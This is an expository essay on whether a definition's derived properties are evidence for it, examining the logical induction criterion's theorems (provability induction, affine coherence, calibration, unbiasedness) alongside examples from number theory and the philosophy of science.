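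The main example concerns square numbers and remainders. For two odd primes, $p$ and $q$, one can ask whether some square leaves the same remainder as $p$ when divided by $q$, and whether some square leaves the same remainder as $q$ when divided by $p$. The two questions have no obvious connection, yet they always have the same answer unless both primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, in which case the answers are opposite. For 5 and 11, both answers are yes. For 3 and 7, the first is no and the second is yes. This is the law of quadratic reciprocity, for which Carl Friedrich Gauss found eight proofs.

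The *Legendre symbol* $\left(\frac{n}{p}\right)$ shortens the law. It is 1 if some square leaves the same remainder as $n$ on division by $p$, −1 if none does, and 0 if $p$ divides $n$. The whole law then fits on one line:

$$\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)=(-1)^{(p-1)(q-1)/4}.$$

Dirichlet used a slightly more general symbol to reduce the eight cases in one of Gauss's proofs to two. This consequence is desirable, but it is weak evidence that the definition is good, because the symbol looks like a trick that moves the separate cases from the theorem into the definition. As Tappenden says, anyone can "unify" the theories of milkshakes and Saturn by defining a property that belongs to both.

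Later mathematics gave evidence that the Legendre symbol was well chosen. The symbol turned out to be well behaved in ways that its definition does not mention. For example, its value for a product $mn$ is always the product of its values for $m$ and $n$. Nearly two centuries of attempts to generalize the law of quadratic reciprocity ended in Artin's reciprocity law, whose central function reduces to the Legendre symbol in the simplest case. Mathematicians had set out to generalize the old law, so its reappearance as a special case is unremarkable, and Tappenden concedes that anyone can rig up generalizations of any theorem. Most such generalizations are dull, but this one explained the old law and connected it with the division of the circle, complex analysis and elliptic functions. Nobody had those connections in mind when choosing the symbol.

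Consequences can also overturn a definition that everyone accepts. Schoolchildren learn that a prime is a number other than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Among whole numbers, this is equivalent to the condition that whenever $p$ divides a product $bc$, it divides $b$ or $c$. The two conditions are not equivalent among numbers of the form $a+b\sqrt{-5}$, for integers $a$ and $b$. In that system, 2 still has no proper factors, but it divides $6=(1-\sqrt{-5})(1+\sqrt{-5})$ without dividing either factor. Number theorists gave the word "prime" to the second condition because the most important facts about primes depend on it. People had used the school definition without error for generations, and no example among the whole numbers could have shown them that it was the less important of the two.

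The standard way to prove that logical inductors have some property is to suppose that a market lacks it and then describe an efficient trader who would make unlimited profits as a result. This favours the criterion in one respect, because the proofs give a common reason for calibration, coherence and the rest, much as a good generalization does. A definition that simply listed those properties would also imply them, but it would not explain why they hold.

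### Principles believed for what they yield

The idea that a starting point can earn support from its results has a long history in the philosophy of mathematics. Russell defended it in a paper to the Cambridge Mathematical Club on 9 March 1907. Textbooks deduce theorems from premises, but he held that, except in advanced work, people do not come to know mathematics in that order. They were sure that 2+2=4 long before anyone proposed logical axioms that imply it. *The epistemological priority of mathematical principles typically precedes their logical priority*, a short note on his paper, describes the method he called *regressive*, in which one starts with the judgements that seem most plausible and looks for the axioms that best account for them. Russell and Whitehead kept to this view in *Principia Mathematica*. *Russell on Logicism and Coherence* (2011) quotes the preface to *Principia*,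 where they write that the chief reason for accepting a theory of the principles of mathematics is always inductive, since the theory has to yield ordinary mathematics.

Kurt Gödel took up the comparison with physics in 1944, writing that axioms need not be evident in themselves if they allow people to deduce things that are evident, as physical laws allow them to deduce what they observe. In 1947 he suggested that an axiom might have so many verifiable consequences, and solve so many problems, that mathematicians would have to accept it even if they saw no inner necessity in it. Philosophers now call this kind of support *extrinsic*, in contrast to the *intrinsic* support that comes from reflecting on the axiom's content. The derived properties of logical inductors are extrinsic support for the definition, which also has intrinsic support from the betting argument.

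The standard objection is that wrong principles also have good consequences. "All whales are fish" and "all fish are mammals" are both false, but together they imply that whales are mammals. Gottlob Frege's system of logic is a more serious example. Frege used one of its axioms, Basic Law V, to derive the laws of arithmetic from logic, as he had hoped, but Russell then showed that the axiom led to a contradiction. Everything follows from a contradiction, so Frege's system proved every statement of arithmetic, true or false.

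The usual reply is that good consequences make a principle more credible without proving it, as successful experiments do for a physical theory. This reply is strongest when the consequences could have counted against the principle. Someone who adds an axiom because it yields a theorem they want learns nothing when the theorem follows. But if the axiom also settles a question they had not considered, and a separate method gives the same answer, the agreement is evidence for the axiom, because the two answers could have differed. Gödel's word "verifiable" suggests checks of this kind.

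A bad definition is harder to detect than a bad axiom because it implies no falsehoods, whereas a bad axiom may imply one that anyone who can add will notice, such as 2+2=5. If logical inductors were badly calibrated, "every logical inductor is badly calibrated" would be just as true a theorem as the one Garrabrant and colleagues proved, which is that they are well calibrated. We can therefore test the definition only by comparing the properties it implies with people's judgements of how a good reasoner behaves. Those judgements are much easier to change after the fact than the sums and observations used to test axioms.

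### Predicted facts and admired theorems

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether a theory gains more support from predicting a fact than from *accommodating* one that its inventor already knew. A derived property that was not on the list of desiderata looks at first like a successful prediction, because the criterion implied it and it turned out to be desirable.

John Worrall holds that how well a fact supports a theory depends on whether the inventor used the fact to build the theory, not on when people learned it. He calls the condition that the fact was not used *use-novelty*. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. The drift still strongly supported general relativity in 1915, because Einstein's equations gave the right amount without an adjustable number that could be set to match it. If he had added a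 constant and tuned it to Mercury, the same agreement would have given the theory little support.

This argument also applies quite well to definitions. A desideratum from 1950 is not weaker evidence because of its age if the people who designed the criterion did not use it. A theorem is not stronger evidence because it was discovered late if they were looking for a criterion that would yield it. This is why the results about expected values are stronger evidence than approximate coherence.

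But Worrall's condition assumes that the fact does not depend on the theory. Mercury's drift is the same whether or not a physicist admires general relativity. A judgement that some property is desirable, however, may exist only because someone proved that the criterion implies the property. An unlisted desideratum can therefore satisfy Worrall's condition, because it played no part in the design of the criterion, and still carry no independent information.

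A partial check on whether a property is evidence for the definition is to imagine that the opposite had been proved. If the expected value of a sum did not approach the sum of the expected values, even in the long run, almost anyone who uses averages would call that a defect, whatever they thought of the criterion. Their judgement that the property is desirable therefore doesn't depend on how the proof came out. If people could as easily have praised the opposite result, the property is not evidence for the definition. A stronger check would be to ask people who have never heard of logical inductors which result they would want.

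In a 2004 paper, Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober explain the advantage of prediction differently. The danger in accommodation is *overfitting*. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten measured points, errors included, and then miss the eleventh badly. A successful prediction is a sign that the theory fits the pattern rather than the errors. On their account, anyone who can inspect the theory and see whether it has too many adjustable parts doesn't need that sign.

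Most of this argument also applies to definitions, because it depends on the form of the criterion and not on when anyone judged its consequences. A criterion with a separate clause for each desideratum would correspond to the curve through every point. The logical induction criterion has no such clauses, but it does have adjustable parts: the polynomial limit on traders' computing time, the continuity of their orders, the weak test for plausible worlds, and the rule that a trader's losses must be bounded. Readers can check whether each part has a purpose of its own (continuity, for instance, ensures that suitable prices exist), but they can't check the drafts that the researchers discarded.

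Judgements of desirability, like measurements, contain errors. Full introspection may not be desirable, and one combination of desiderata is impossible to satisfy, so at least one of the intuitions behind it must be given up. If a definition satisfied every item on such a list, we would suspect that someone had fitted it to the errors as well.

A researcher can also overfit by keeping the definition fixed and adjusting the desiderata, which serve as the data, to fit it. This has no close parallel in the curve example. It is possible because desiderata begin as ordinary sentences that someone has to turn into mathematics. "Beliefs should fit together before the proofs arrive" could mean on every day, on all but finitely many days, or only in the limit. A researcher who tries the strongest version first and weakens it until the proof goes through will always arrive at some theorem that can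 be named after the desideratum.

### The likelihood-ratio test

Probability theory has a standard measure for how far a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. Let $R$ be the hypothesis that a definition is right, meaning adequate for the role it has to play, and $W$ the hypothesis that it is wrong. Let $E$ be the fact that everything satisfying the definition has a certain property. Bayes' theorem then gives

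$$\frac{P(R\mid E)}{P(W\mid E)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(W)}\times\frac{P(E\mid R)}{P(E\mid W)}.$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the property if the definition is right divided by its probability if the definition is wrong. The property supports the definition only if the ratio is greater than 1, and supports it strongly only if a wrong definition would probably have lacked the property.

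Suppose a right definition would have a certain property with probability 0.99. If one in five wrong definitions would also have it, finding the property multiplies the odds that the definition is right by about 5, so even odds become about 5 to 1. If nine in ten wrong definitions would have it, finding it multiplies the odds by only 1.1. But finding that the definition lacks this common property would divide the odds by ten, because a right definition would lack it with probability 0.01 and a wrong one with probability 0.1. A property that nearly every definition has is therefore worth checking, even though finding it is only weak evidence that the definition is right.

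Carnap's theory of probability contains an example of a property that cannot discriminate between definitions. *On Inductive Logic* begins with complete descriptions of every possible state of a small world and gives them positive weights that add up to 1. The degree to which evidence $e$ confirms a hypothesis $h$ is the total weight of the states where both hold divided by the total weight of the states where $e$ holds. Two balls, each either red or not, have four possible states, and we can compare two ways of weighting them.

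| Weighting | Both red | Only first red | Only second red | Neither red | Probability that the second is red, given that the first is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Under weighting A, a reasoner gives the second ball a probability of one half of being red and keeps it there after seeing that the first is red. Under weighting B, the reasoner also starts at one half but learns from the first ball. Both weightings obey Bayes' theorem and the rules for adding and multiplying probabilities, as does every other choice of positive weights. Carnap concludes that these theorems, though fundamental, form only a small and weak part of inductive logic. Deriving Bayes' theorem from weighting A would prove something true and desirable, but it would not favor A over B, because the likelihood ratio between them would be exactly 1. Learning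 from experience does distinguish the two weightings, because it occurs only under B.

The same trouble can arise with logical inductors. Any logical inductor can be slowed down so that on day $n$ the new market shows the prices that the original had on day $\log_2 n$, rounded up. On day one million, it shows the prices of day 20. Every price still approaches the same limit, so the slow market keeps every property that depends only on limits, including coherence in the limit and non-dogmatism. But it is no longer guaranteed to recognize the $n$th theorem of a sequence by day $n$. Of these properties, only those that hold in a timely manner can therefore count against a definition that admits such markets.

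$P(E\mid W)$ depends on which wrong definitions $W$ covers. It should cover those that competent researchers might have proposed and defended, many of which would share the more obvious virtues. If $W$ instead covers every condition that anyone could impose on a market, hardly any wrong definition will make its markets well calibrated, and calibration will look like overwhelming evidence, even though nobody was tempted by most of those conditions.

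The other difficulty is that $E$ is a theorem. Under the ordinary laws of probability, it has probability 1 on either hypothesis, so the ratio is always 1 and no mathematical consequence can support a definition. The test makes sense only for someone who does not yet know what follows from the definition, so it relies on the kind of uncertainty that logical inductors are supposed to model. Once the proof is known, the probabilities have to describe what one should have expected beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar device in Carnap's theory, which can measure support from an initial probability so that facts already known still count. The general difficulty is called the problem of old evidence.

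### Four questions for each property

Nobody has exact values for these probabilities, but four questions help to estimate them.

1. *Was it aimed at?* A criterion that researchers selected for a property has it whether or not the criterion is right, which pushes $P(E\mid W)$ towards 1. Use-novelty matters for this reason, and a property that the researchers sought without announcing it is no better off than one they announced.

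2. *Would a poor definition also have it?* Even a property that nobody sought may be easy to come by. One way to find out is to construct a bad reasoner that has it, such as the slowed-down market.

3. *Was its formal statement fixed beforehand?* If the researchers chose the mathematical version after seeing what they could prove, then $E$ amounts to "some version of the property holds", and most wrong definitions would satisfy some version too. A formal statement published earlier, for other purposes, removes the doubt.

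4. *Is it desirable on reflection?* This question concerns $P(E\mid R)$. If a good reasoner has no need of the property, there is no reason to expect it from a right definition, and deriving it earns no credit. If a good reasoner would avoid it, the theorem counts against the definition.

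## Believing provable patterns before the proofs arrive

A logical inductor comes to give theorems a probability close to 1 before anyone has proved them, provided a program can write the theorems down quickly. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result *provability induction*. If $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$ is an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, then

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)=1.$$

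If the axioms instead refute every sentence in the sequence, the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ tends to 0. The length of the proofs makes no difference. Even if the first theorem takes one day to prove, the second ten days and the third a hundred, so that the deductive process falls further and further behind, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ still approaches a dollar.

### A trader who can wait

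The proof describes a trader that would exploit any market that lacked this property. Suppose a market always prices the $n$th theorem at 90 cents on day $n$, and the $n$th proof arrives on day $2^n$. The trader buys one share of the first theorem, waits for its proof, and then buys a share of that day's theorem. Its position, in dollars, changes as follows.

| Day of purchase | Theorem bought | Day the proof arrives | Lowest plausible net worth while waiting | Net worth after the proof |
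|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\phi_1$ | 2 | −0.90 | +0.10 |
| 2 | $\phi_2$ | 4 | −0.80 | +0.20 |
| 4 | $\phi_4$ | 16 | −0.70 | +0.30 |
| 16 | $\phi_{16}$ | 65,536 | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| 65,536 | $\phi_{65{,}536}$ | $2^{65{,}536}$ | −0.50 | +0.50 |

The last date in the table has 19,729 digits, and by then the trader has made 50 cents. It still exploits the market, because it never risks losing more than 90 cents, there is always another underpriced theorem to buy, and the definition of exploitation has no time limit.

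In the general proof, the threshold is $1-\varepsilon$ for any $\varepsilon>0$. The trader buys a share when the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ is below this threshold, waits for the proof, and repeats. If the price is that low on infinitely many days, the trader gains at least $\varepsilon$ infinitely often and never risks more than a dollar. No efficient trader can do this against a logical inductor. So for each $\varepsilon$ the price is below $1-\varepsilon$ on only finitely many days, which means the price converges to 1. For refutable sentences, the trader sells instead of buying.

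The trader can work within its limited computing time because it never has to prove anything. It only writes down the day's sentence and checks whether the deductive process has settled its last purchase. If that check is slow, the trader can finish it on a later day, when it has more computing time. It also has to taper its orders near the threshold, because an abrupt rule is not allowed. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this trader to make the proof easy, and a cleverer one would profit faster. For example, a trader that bought at 90 cents a share and reinvested its winnings would double its stake after seven proofs.

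### What the market learns

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a program, prg, that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although the axioms do not prove that it always will. Its running time grows quickly with the input. For any single $n$, the claim "prg($n$) is 0, 1 or 2" has a proof, because anyone can run the program to the end and look. The claim is also quick to write down, since it contains the program's code and not its result. These claims therefore form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, and from some point on the market prices the $n$th claim close to a dollar by day $n$. If the deductive process needs until day $f(n)$ to finish the run, the market is $f(n)-n$ days ahead of it. (The results about consistency and halting come from applying the same theorem to other sequences.)

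The market learns to assign high probability to the program outputting 0, 1 or 2 on each new input. It need not assign probability approaching 1 to the general claim that the program does so on *every* input. That claim has no proof, so provability induction does not apply to it.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare such a sequence to the brilliant formulas of Srinivasa Ramanujan, which he often produced without rigorous proofs. The market is like G. H. Hardy, who verified them slowly. Once Hardy had confirmed enough of the formulas, he could trust new ones whose proofs were far beyond him. In the published algorithm, one trader buys every formula on the list, and each proof gives it more money to spend on the next.

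The analogy works only for a Ramanujan who never makes a mistake. If one formula in a hundred were false, the list would not be a sequence of theorems, and a price close to a dollar for every formula would be too high.

### Staying right, and not putting off a price

It would be little use for a market to price the $n$th theorem at 99 cents on day $n$ if the price could fall to 50 cents the following week. Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out with a theorem they call *persistence of knowledge*. If the limiting prices of an efficiently computable sequence of sentences approach an efficiently computable sequence of probabilities $p_n$, then

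$$\sup_{m\ge n}\,|\mathbb{P}_m(\phi_n)-p_n|\to 0.$$

The limiting price of a theorem is a dollar, so from some $n$ on, the price of the $n$th theorem is close to a dollar on day $n$ and every later day.

Both results require the pattern of right answers to be one that a program can produce quickly. The claims "digit number $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$ of pi is a 7" have no such pattern as far as anyone knows. Each will end at 0 or 1, but there seems to be no quick way to tell which. For sequences like this there is a third theorem, *preemptive learning*. Let $h_n$ be the highest price that $\phi_n$ will reach, or come arbitrarily close to, on day $n$ or later. Then

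$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}h_n=\liminf_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n).$$

Suppose every sentence in a sequence eventually reaches 70 cents. If the market kept pricing the $n$th sentence at 50 cents on day $n$, a trader could buy at 50, wait, sell at 70 and start again, without needing a proof. The price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ must therefore be close to 70 cents or higher from some point on. A matching theorem about the lowest later price shows that the market can't persistently start too high.

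If the price of each claim about pi is going to stay at 10 cents for a long time before a calculation settles the claim, preemptive learning implies that the market will price the $n$th claim at about 10 cents by day $n$. It gives no reason to expect a price of 10 cents rather than 40.

### Relations between sentences

Provability induction covers the claim that prg($n$) is 0, 1 or 2, but not the three claims "prg($n$)=0", "prg($n$)=1" and "prg($n$)=2", each of which may be true for some inputs and false for others. We can still expect a reasoner who cannot yet tell which one is true to give them probabilities that sum to 1. Coherence in the limit does not require this at any finite time, so a reasoner could satisfy it even if it put 100 percent on both "prg(7)=0" and "prg(7)=1" until the program finished running, then corrected itself.

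For a logical inductor, the sum of the three prices on day $n$ approaches one dollar as $n$ grows. Suppose the prices were 50, 40 and 30 cents. A trader could sell one share of each claim for a total of $1.20. Exactly one claim is true, so the trader would owe one dollar and keep 20 cents, whichever claim that is. If the prices summed to less than a dollar, the trader could profit by buying all three instead.

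The trader has to wait for this profit to become certain. The three equations may be unrelated atoms in a plausible world, so at first all three can be true in some plausible world, where the trader loses $1.80. Once the deductive process has excluded such worlds, the trader can safely repeat the sale. If the sum differs from a dollar by more than some fixed amount infinitely often, the trader exploits the market.

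*Affine coherence* extends this to linear relations in general. Let $A_n=c+\alpha_1\phi_1+\dots+\alpha_k\phi_k$ be a combination of sentences with numerical coefficients, where the sentences and coefficients may change with $n$. Its value in a world, $\mathbb{W}(A_n)$, comes from replacing each true sentence by 1 and each false one by 0. Its value in the market comes from replacing each sentence by its price. If a program can list the combinations efficiently and the total size of the coefficients stays below some fixed bound, then

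$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\,\inf_{\mathbb{W}}\mathbb{W}(A_n)\;\le\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_\infty(A_n)\;\le\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(A_n),$$

where $\mathbb{W}$ ranges over the worlds consistent with the axioms and $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ is the limiting price. The corresponding inequalities hold for upper limits. So if $A_n$ is worth at least $b$ in every consistent world, its market value on day $n$ cannot keep falling below $b$ by any fixed margin. When $A_n$ is a single theorem, this is provability induction.

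Suppose prg outputs 0 on input $n$ whenever a second program, helper, reports an error on $n$. The price of "prg($n$)=0" must then become at least as high as the price of "helper($n$) reports an error", up to a vanishing difference. Or suppose exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, but it is hard to tell which. The seven prices will eventually sum to about 3, and will keep doing so as new proofs push individual prices up and down.

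Because the coefficients must be bounded, the theorem covers a choice among any fixed number of cases, whether three or three thousand, but not a choice among $n$ cases on day $n$. Small errors in a growing number of prices could add up to a large one.

### How much a wrong definition could match

Belief in theorems in the limit is very weak evidence for a definition because, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out in their 2017 paper, it is easy to achieve. A reasoner can do it without ever anticipating anything, by giving each theorem probability 0 until its proof turns up and 1 afterwards. Demski's 2012 algorithm already had the stronger property of coherence in the limit. Wrong definitions can easily share this kind of success, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

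Being right in a timely manner is much harder than being right eventually. Provability induction excludes two kinds of reasoner. One waits for proofs, so it fails to be right in time when proofs come late. The other gives every sentence probability 1, so it does well on theorems but is wrong about every refutable sentence.

Provability induction does not exclude every bad reasoner. If we round a logical inductor's prices to a dollar when they are above 50 cents and to zero otherwise, the rounded market still satisfies both halves of provability induction, since the original prices approach a dollar for theorems and zero for refutable sentences. But if the distant digits of pi are as hard to predict as they seem, the original market will price each possible value of such a digit at about 10 cents, and the rounded market will price all ten at zero, ruling out every possible value. Affine coherence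 excludes this market because the ten prices have to sum to a dollar, so it is better evidence than provability induction alone. However, prices of 98, 1 and 1 cents for the three outputs of prg also sum to a dollar, and they would be terrible if the three outputs were equally common.

The researchers had also been looking for timely belief before they had the criterion. Timely belief follows from inductive coherence, which Garrabrant and three others proposed earlier in 2016. In a triple made up of a theorem and two copies of a contradiction, exactly one member is true, so inductive coherence requires the three probabilities to approach a sum of 1. It also requires the probability of a contradiction to approach 0, so the probability of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ must approach 1. This is the first half of provability induction. A triple made up of a refutable sentence, its negation and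 a contradiction gives the second half.

Provability induction therefore does not count as an unsought success, even though it fits the list of desiderata only loosely. But nobody can suspect the researchers of weakening its formal statement until they could prove it, because a condition that implies it had already been published. Affine coherence has a stronger claim to being unsought, because the earlier condition covered sums over triples, while the criterion implies linear relations of every kind that a program can list, within the bound on the coefficients.

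Timely belief is almost certainly desirable. If a mathematician had seen ten thousand outputs of prg, all of them 0, 1 or 2, and still gave even odds that the next would be something else, they would seem obtuse.

### Whether the theorem only restates the criterion

Provability induction may be too close to the criterion to be evidence for it. Garrabrant and colleagues introduce their theorems by arguing informally that if an efficient method can identify a pattern and the prices do not come to reflect it, a clever trader can use the method to exploit the market. Saying that the market learns efficient patterns then looks like another way of saying that no efficient trader can profit from them. If so, anyone who had read the definition could have predicted the theorem, whether or not the definition was right, and would learn almost nothing new from it.

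One reply is that provability induction puts no bound on the length of the proofs. Traders have to work in polynomial time, but the theorem also covers patterns whose instances they can't verify in that time. In their slides, Garrabrant and colleagues take any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, and use a standard self-reference technique to construct, for each $n$, a sentence $G(n)$ that is provably equivalent to "there is no proof of $G(n)$ in $f(n)$ characters or fewer".

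If $G(n)$ had a proof of at most $f(n)$ characters, the axioms would prove both $G(n)$ and its negation, so if the axioms are consistent, no such proof exists. A search through every string of up to $f(n)$ characters would confirm this, and the record of that search would be a longer proof of $G(n)$. Writing $G(n)$ down takes only about as many steps as $n$ has digits. Even if $f$ is the Ackermann function, a logical inductor eventually learns to believe each $G(n)$ by day $n$, though there is no bound on how long it takes to start doing so.

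The trader can enforce this because waiting costs it nothing. If the criterion made traders pay interest on money tied up in shares, a share bought at 90 cents would lose money unless its proof came fairly soon, and the argument from the patient trader would work only for theorems with short proofs. The informal slogan "no efficient bettor can profit" would still describe any market that met this revised criterion, so the slogan cannot be equivalent to a theorem whose proof depends on traders paying no interest.

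The rounded market satisfies provability induction but is exploitable, so the criterion also requires more than provability induction. A trader could buy all ten claims about a digit of pi for nothing, collect a dollar once the deductive process settled the digit, and repeat this forever with later digits.

These replies show that the theorem does more than restate the definition, but it still follows closely from it. The proof needs only one trader, which buys cheaply and waits. The surprising part, that proof length doesn't matter, comes from a definition of exploitation that counts a profit however late it arrives. Someone who thinks a reasoner needn't worry about losing ten cents on day $2^{65{,}536}$ already has a reason to reject that definition, and provability induction should do little to change their mind.

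## Calibration and statistical patterns

A reasoner is *calibrated* if, of the claims to which it gives probability $p$, about a share $p$ are true. Affine coherence does not guarantee calibration, because it allows a market to price the three possible outputs of prg at 98, 1 and 1 cents even if they are equally common. Only a third of the claims priced at 98 cents would then be true. People are often poorly calibrated too. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes Philip Tetlock's finding that between 1985 and 2005 optimistic pundits gave a probability of 65 percent to rosy scenarios that happened 15 percent of the time, while pessimists gave 70 percent to bleak scenarios that happened 12 percent of the time.

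### The calibration theorem

To check a market's calibration, we can take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences and look up the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$. We then pick out the days when that price was in some range, say 79 to 81 cents, and find what share of those days' sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a logical inductor's prices fall in the range often enough, and the share of true sentences converges, then its limit lies in the range. They call this *recurring calibration*.

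The theorem applies only to sequences of decidable sentences, because an undecidable sentence is never proved or disproved and so can't be used to judge the accuracy of the market's prices.

The rule for picking out days also has to be continuous. A day on which the price $x$ lies between $a$ and $b$ gets the weight

$$w=\min\Big(1,\ \frac{x-a}{\delta},\ \frac{b-x}{\delta}\Big),$$

and every other day gets weight zero. With a range of 79 to 81 cents and a margin $\delta$ of half a cent, a price of 80 cents counts fully, a price of 79.2 cents counts as 0.4 of a day, and a price of 79 cents doesn't count. "Often enough" means that the weights add up to infinity.

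If the share of true sentences does not converge, the theorem guarantees only that it has a *limit point* in the range, a value to which the share comes arbitrarily close infinitely often.

### How the right probabilities can look wrong

Garrabrant and colleagues use an example to show why the guarantee is so weak in that case. Their sequence consists of blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. All the sentences in a block are equivalent to the claim that a particular, very distant digit of pi is even, and each block has its own digit. A reasoner who cannot predict these digits should give every sentence a probability of 50 percent. Suppose the digits for the first five blocks are even, odd, even, odd and even.

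| Block | Sentences in the block | Verdict | Sentences so far | True so far | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | True | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | False | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 100 | True | 111 | 101 | 91% |
| 4 | 1,000 | False | 1,111 | 101 | 9% |
| 5 | 10,000 | True | 11,111 | 10,101 | 91% |

The reasoner assigned every sentence a probability of 50 percent, but the share of true sentences was 50 percent only on days 2, 20, 202 and 2,020. The 10,000 sentences in the fifth block amount to one guess repeated 10,000 times, so counting them separately exaggerates the error.

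One could try to correct for this by checking the reasoner's conditional probabilities, that is, its probability for each sentence given the verdicts on the earlier ones. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that this would help, because there are $2^{n-1}$ possible combinations of verdicts on the first $n-1$ sentences, and calculating the unconditional probability of the $n$th sentence from that many conditional probabilities would accumulate too many small errors.

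### Bias that an efficient test could find

Calibration is also easy to fake, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out. Suppose a reasoner has assigned a probability of 80 percent to 100 claims, of which only 70 are true. If it also assigns 80 percent to 50 claims it knows to be true, then 120 of the 150, or 80 percent, are true, and its record is perfectly calibrated.

A test that could tell the two groups apart would expose the trick. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a more general theorem, *recurring unbiasedness*, in which the weights $w_i$ can depend on much more than whether the price lies in a range. Any efficient program may choose them, and they may vary continuously with the market's prices, as long as each lies between 0 and 1 and they add up to infinity. Let $\mathrm{Thm}(\phi_i)$ be 1 if $\phi_i$ is a theorem and 0 otherwise. The market's bias up to day $n$ is then

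$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n}w_i\,\big(\mathbb{P}_i(\phi_i)-\mathrm{Thm}(\phi_i)\big)}{\sum_{i\le n}w_i}.$$

For a logical inductor, zero is always a limit point of this bias, and if the bias converges, it converges to zero. Recurring calibration is the special case in which the weights select sentences whose prices fall in a given range.

If the bias stayed below zero by a fixed margin from some day on, the market would be underpricing the selected sentences. A trader could buy them in small amounts, in proportion to the weights, until it had used up a fixed budget. Once the sentences were decided, it would have made a fixed percentage on that budget and could start again. The same argument, with selling in place of buying, rules out a bias that stays above zero by a fixed margin. Because each new day changes the average less and less, the bias can't keep crossing zero without coming arbitrarily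 close to it.

The freedom to choose weights matters for the blocks. A market that priced every sentence in them at 90 cents would pass the test that weights all days equally, because the share of true sentences keeps passing through 90 percent. But if the digits behave like coin tosses, the market would fail a test that uses one sentence from each block, because only half of those sentences would be true.

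A further theorem, *unbiasedness from feedback*, shows that the bias converges to zero even on badly behaved sequences if the selected sentences are so far apart that an efficient program can work out the verdict on each before the market has to price the next. If such a market kept underpricing the selected sentences, a trader could stake a small fixed fraction of its wealth on each one and sell at the next selection, by which time the market would have learned the verdict. The trader's wealth would grow without limit, and it could never lose more than the dollar it started with because it stakes only a fraction of its wealth each time. Without such feedback, the trader might have to place thousands of bets on the same digit before learning the outcome of the first.

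### Ten cents for a digit of pi

All these theorems concern averages over many days. For sequences that look random, Garrabrant and colleagues prove something about the individual prices. They call a sequence of decidable sentences *pseudorandom with frequency $p$* if, under every weighting of the kind just described, the weighted share of true sentences converges to $p$. In other words, no efficient method can pick out a subsequence that is true more or less often than the rest, even if it consults the market's prices. If an efficiently computable sequence is pseudorandom with frequency $p$, then

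$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)=p.$$

If the market keeps pricing the claims "digit number $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$ of pi is a 7" at 7 cents, a trader can buy them, never holding more than one undecided share in total and buying more as earlier claims are decided. Its purchases form a weighting, so about a tenth of them pay out. A thousand shares would cost 70 dollars and return about 100. The trader cannot tell whether any particular digit is a 7, and it may lose money at first, but its possible losses are limited and its expected profit is 3 cents per share. Even if the market mispriced only one digit in a million, the trader could profit by buying on just those days.

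The market's price for the $n$th claim on day $n$ therefore approaches 10 cents, provided that the digits are this hard to predict. Nobody has proved that they are, but the assumption is modest in that a sequence of truth values set by tosses of a biased coin would almost surely satisfy it.

The blocks do not count as pseudorandom under this definition because the share of true sentences in them never converges. A stronger version of the theorem covers them by using only *patient* weightings, which place a bounded total weight on the days between $n$ and some later day $f(n)$. If $f(n)$ is far enough after $n$, a patient weighting can't give the 10,000 copies of one guess 10,000 times the weight of a single guess. So if nobody can efficiently predict the digits, a logical inductor's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents, even if its calibration record looks very bad along the way.

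This is much harder to satisfy than calibration. For example, the rounded market that satisfies provability induction fails this requirement, because it prices every claim about a distant digit of pi at zero. Provability induction is a special case of the new theorem, because a sequence of theorems is pseudorandom with frequency 1.

### Calibration without knowledge

Calibration is weak evidence for a definition if a poor reasoner can easily achieve it. Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that calibration is easy to achieve. They treat forecasting as a game in which Nature chooses the weather and a forecaster tries to stay calibrated. If the forecaster may use random numbers to choose each forecast, some method almost surely keeps the forecasts close to the observed frequencies, whatever the weather.

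Their 2011 survey gives a short proof. Suppose first that Nature had to announce the probabilities it will use to choose the weather. The forecaster could then calculate the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest permitted forecast and stay calibrated. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster in such a game can do as well without the announcement by choosing the right mixture of strategies. So the method exists even though the forecaster knows nothing about weather.

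Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who gives a 50 percent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. One who gives 10 percent before each dry day and 90 percent before each wet day is miscalibrated but more useful to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The average squared error is 0.25 for the first forecaster and 0.01 for the second.

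The problem remains under stricter tests, which check the forecasts separately on even-numbered days, on days after rain, or on any other days selected by a rule based on the past. Foster and Vohra report a result of Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass all the tests in any countable collection, including every test that a computer could carry out. This result is close to the unbiasedness theorems for logical inductors, in which the average price must also match the frequency of truth on many subsequences.

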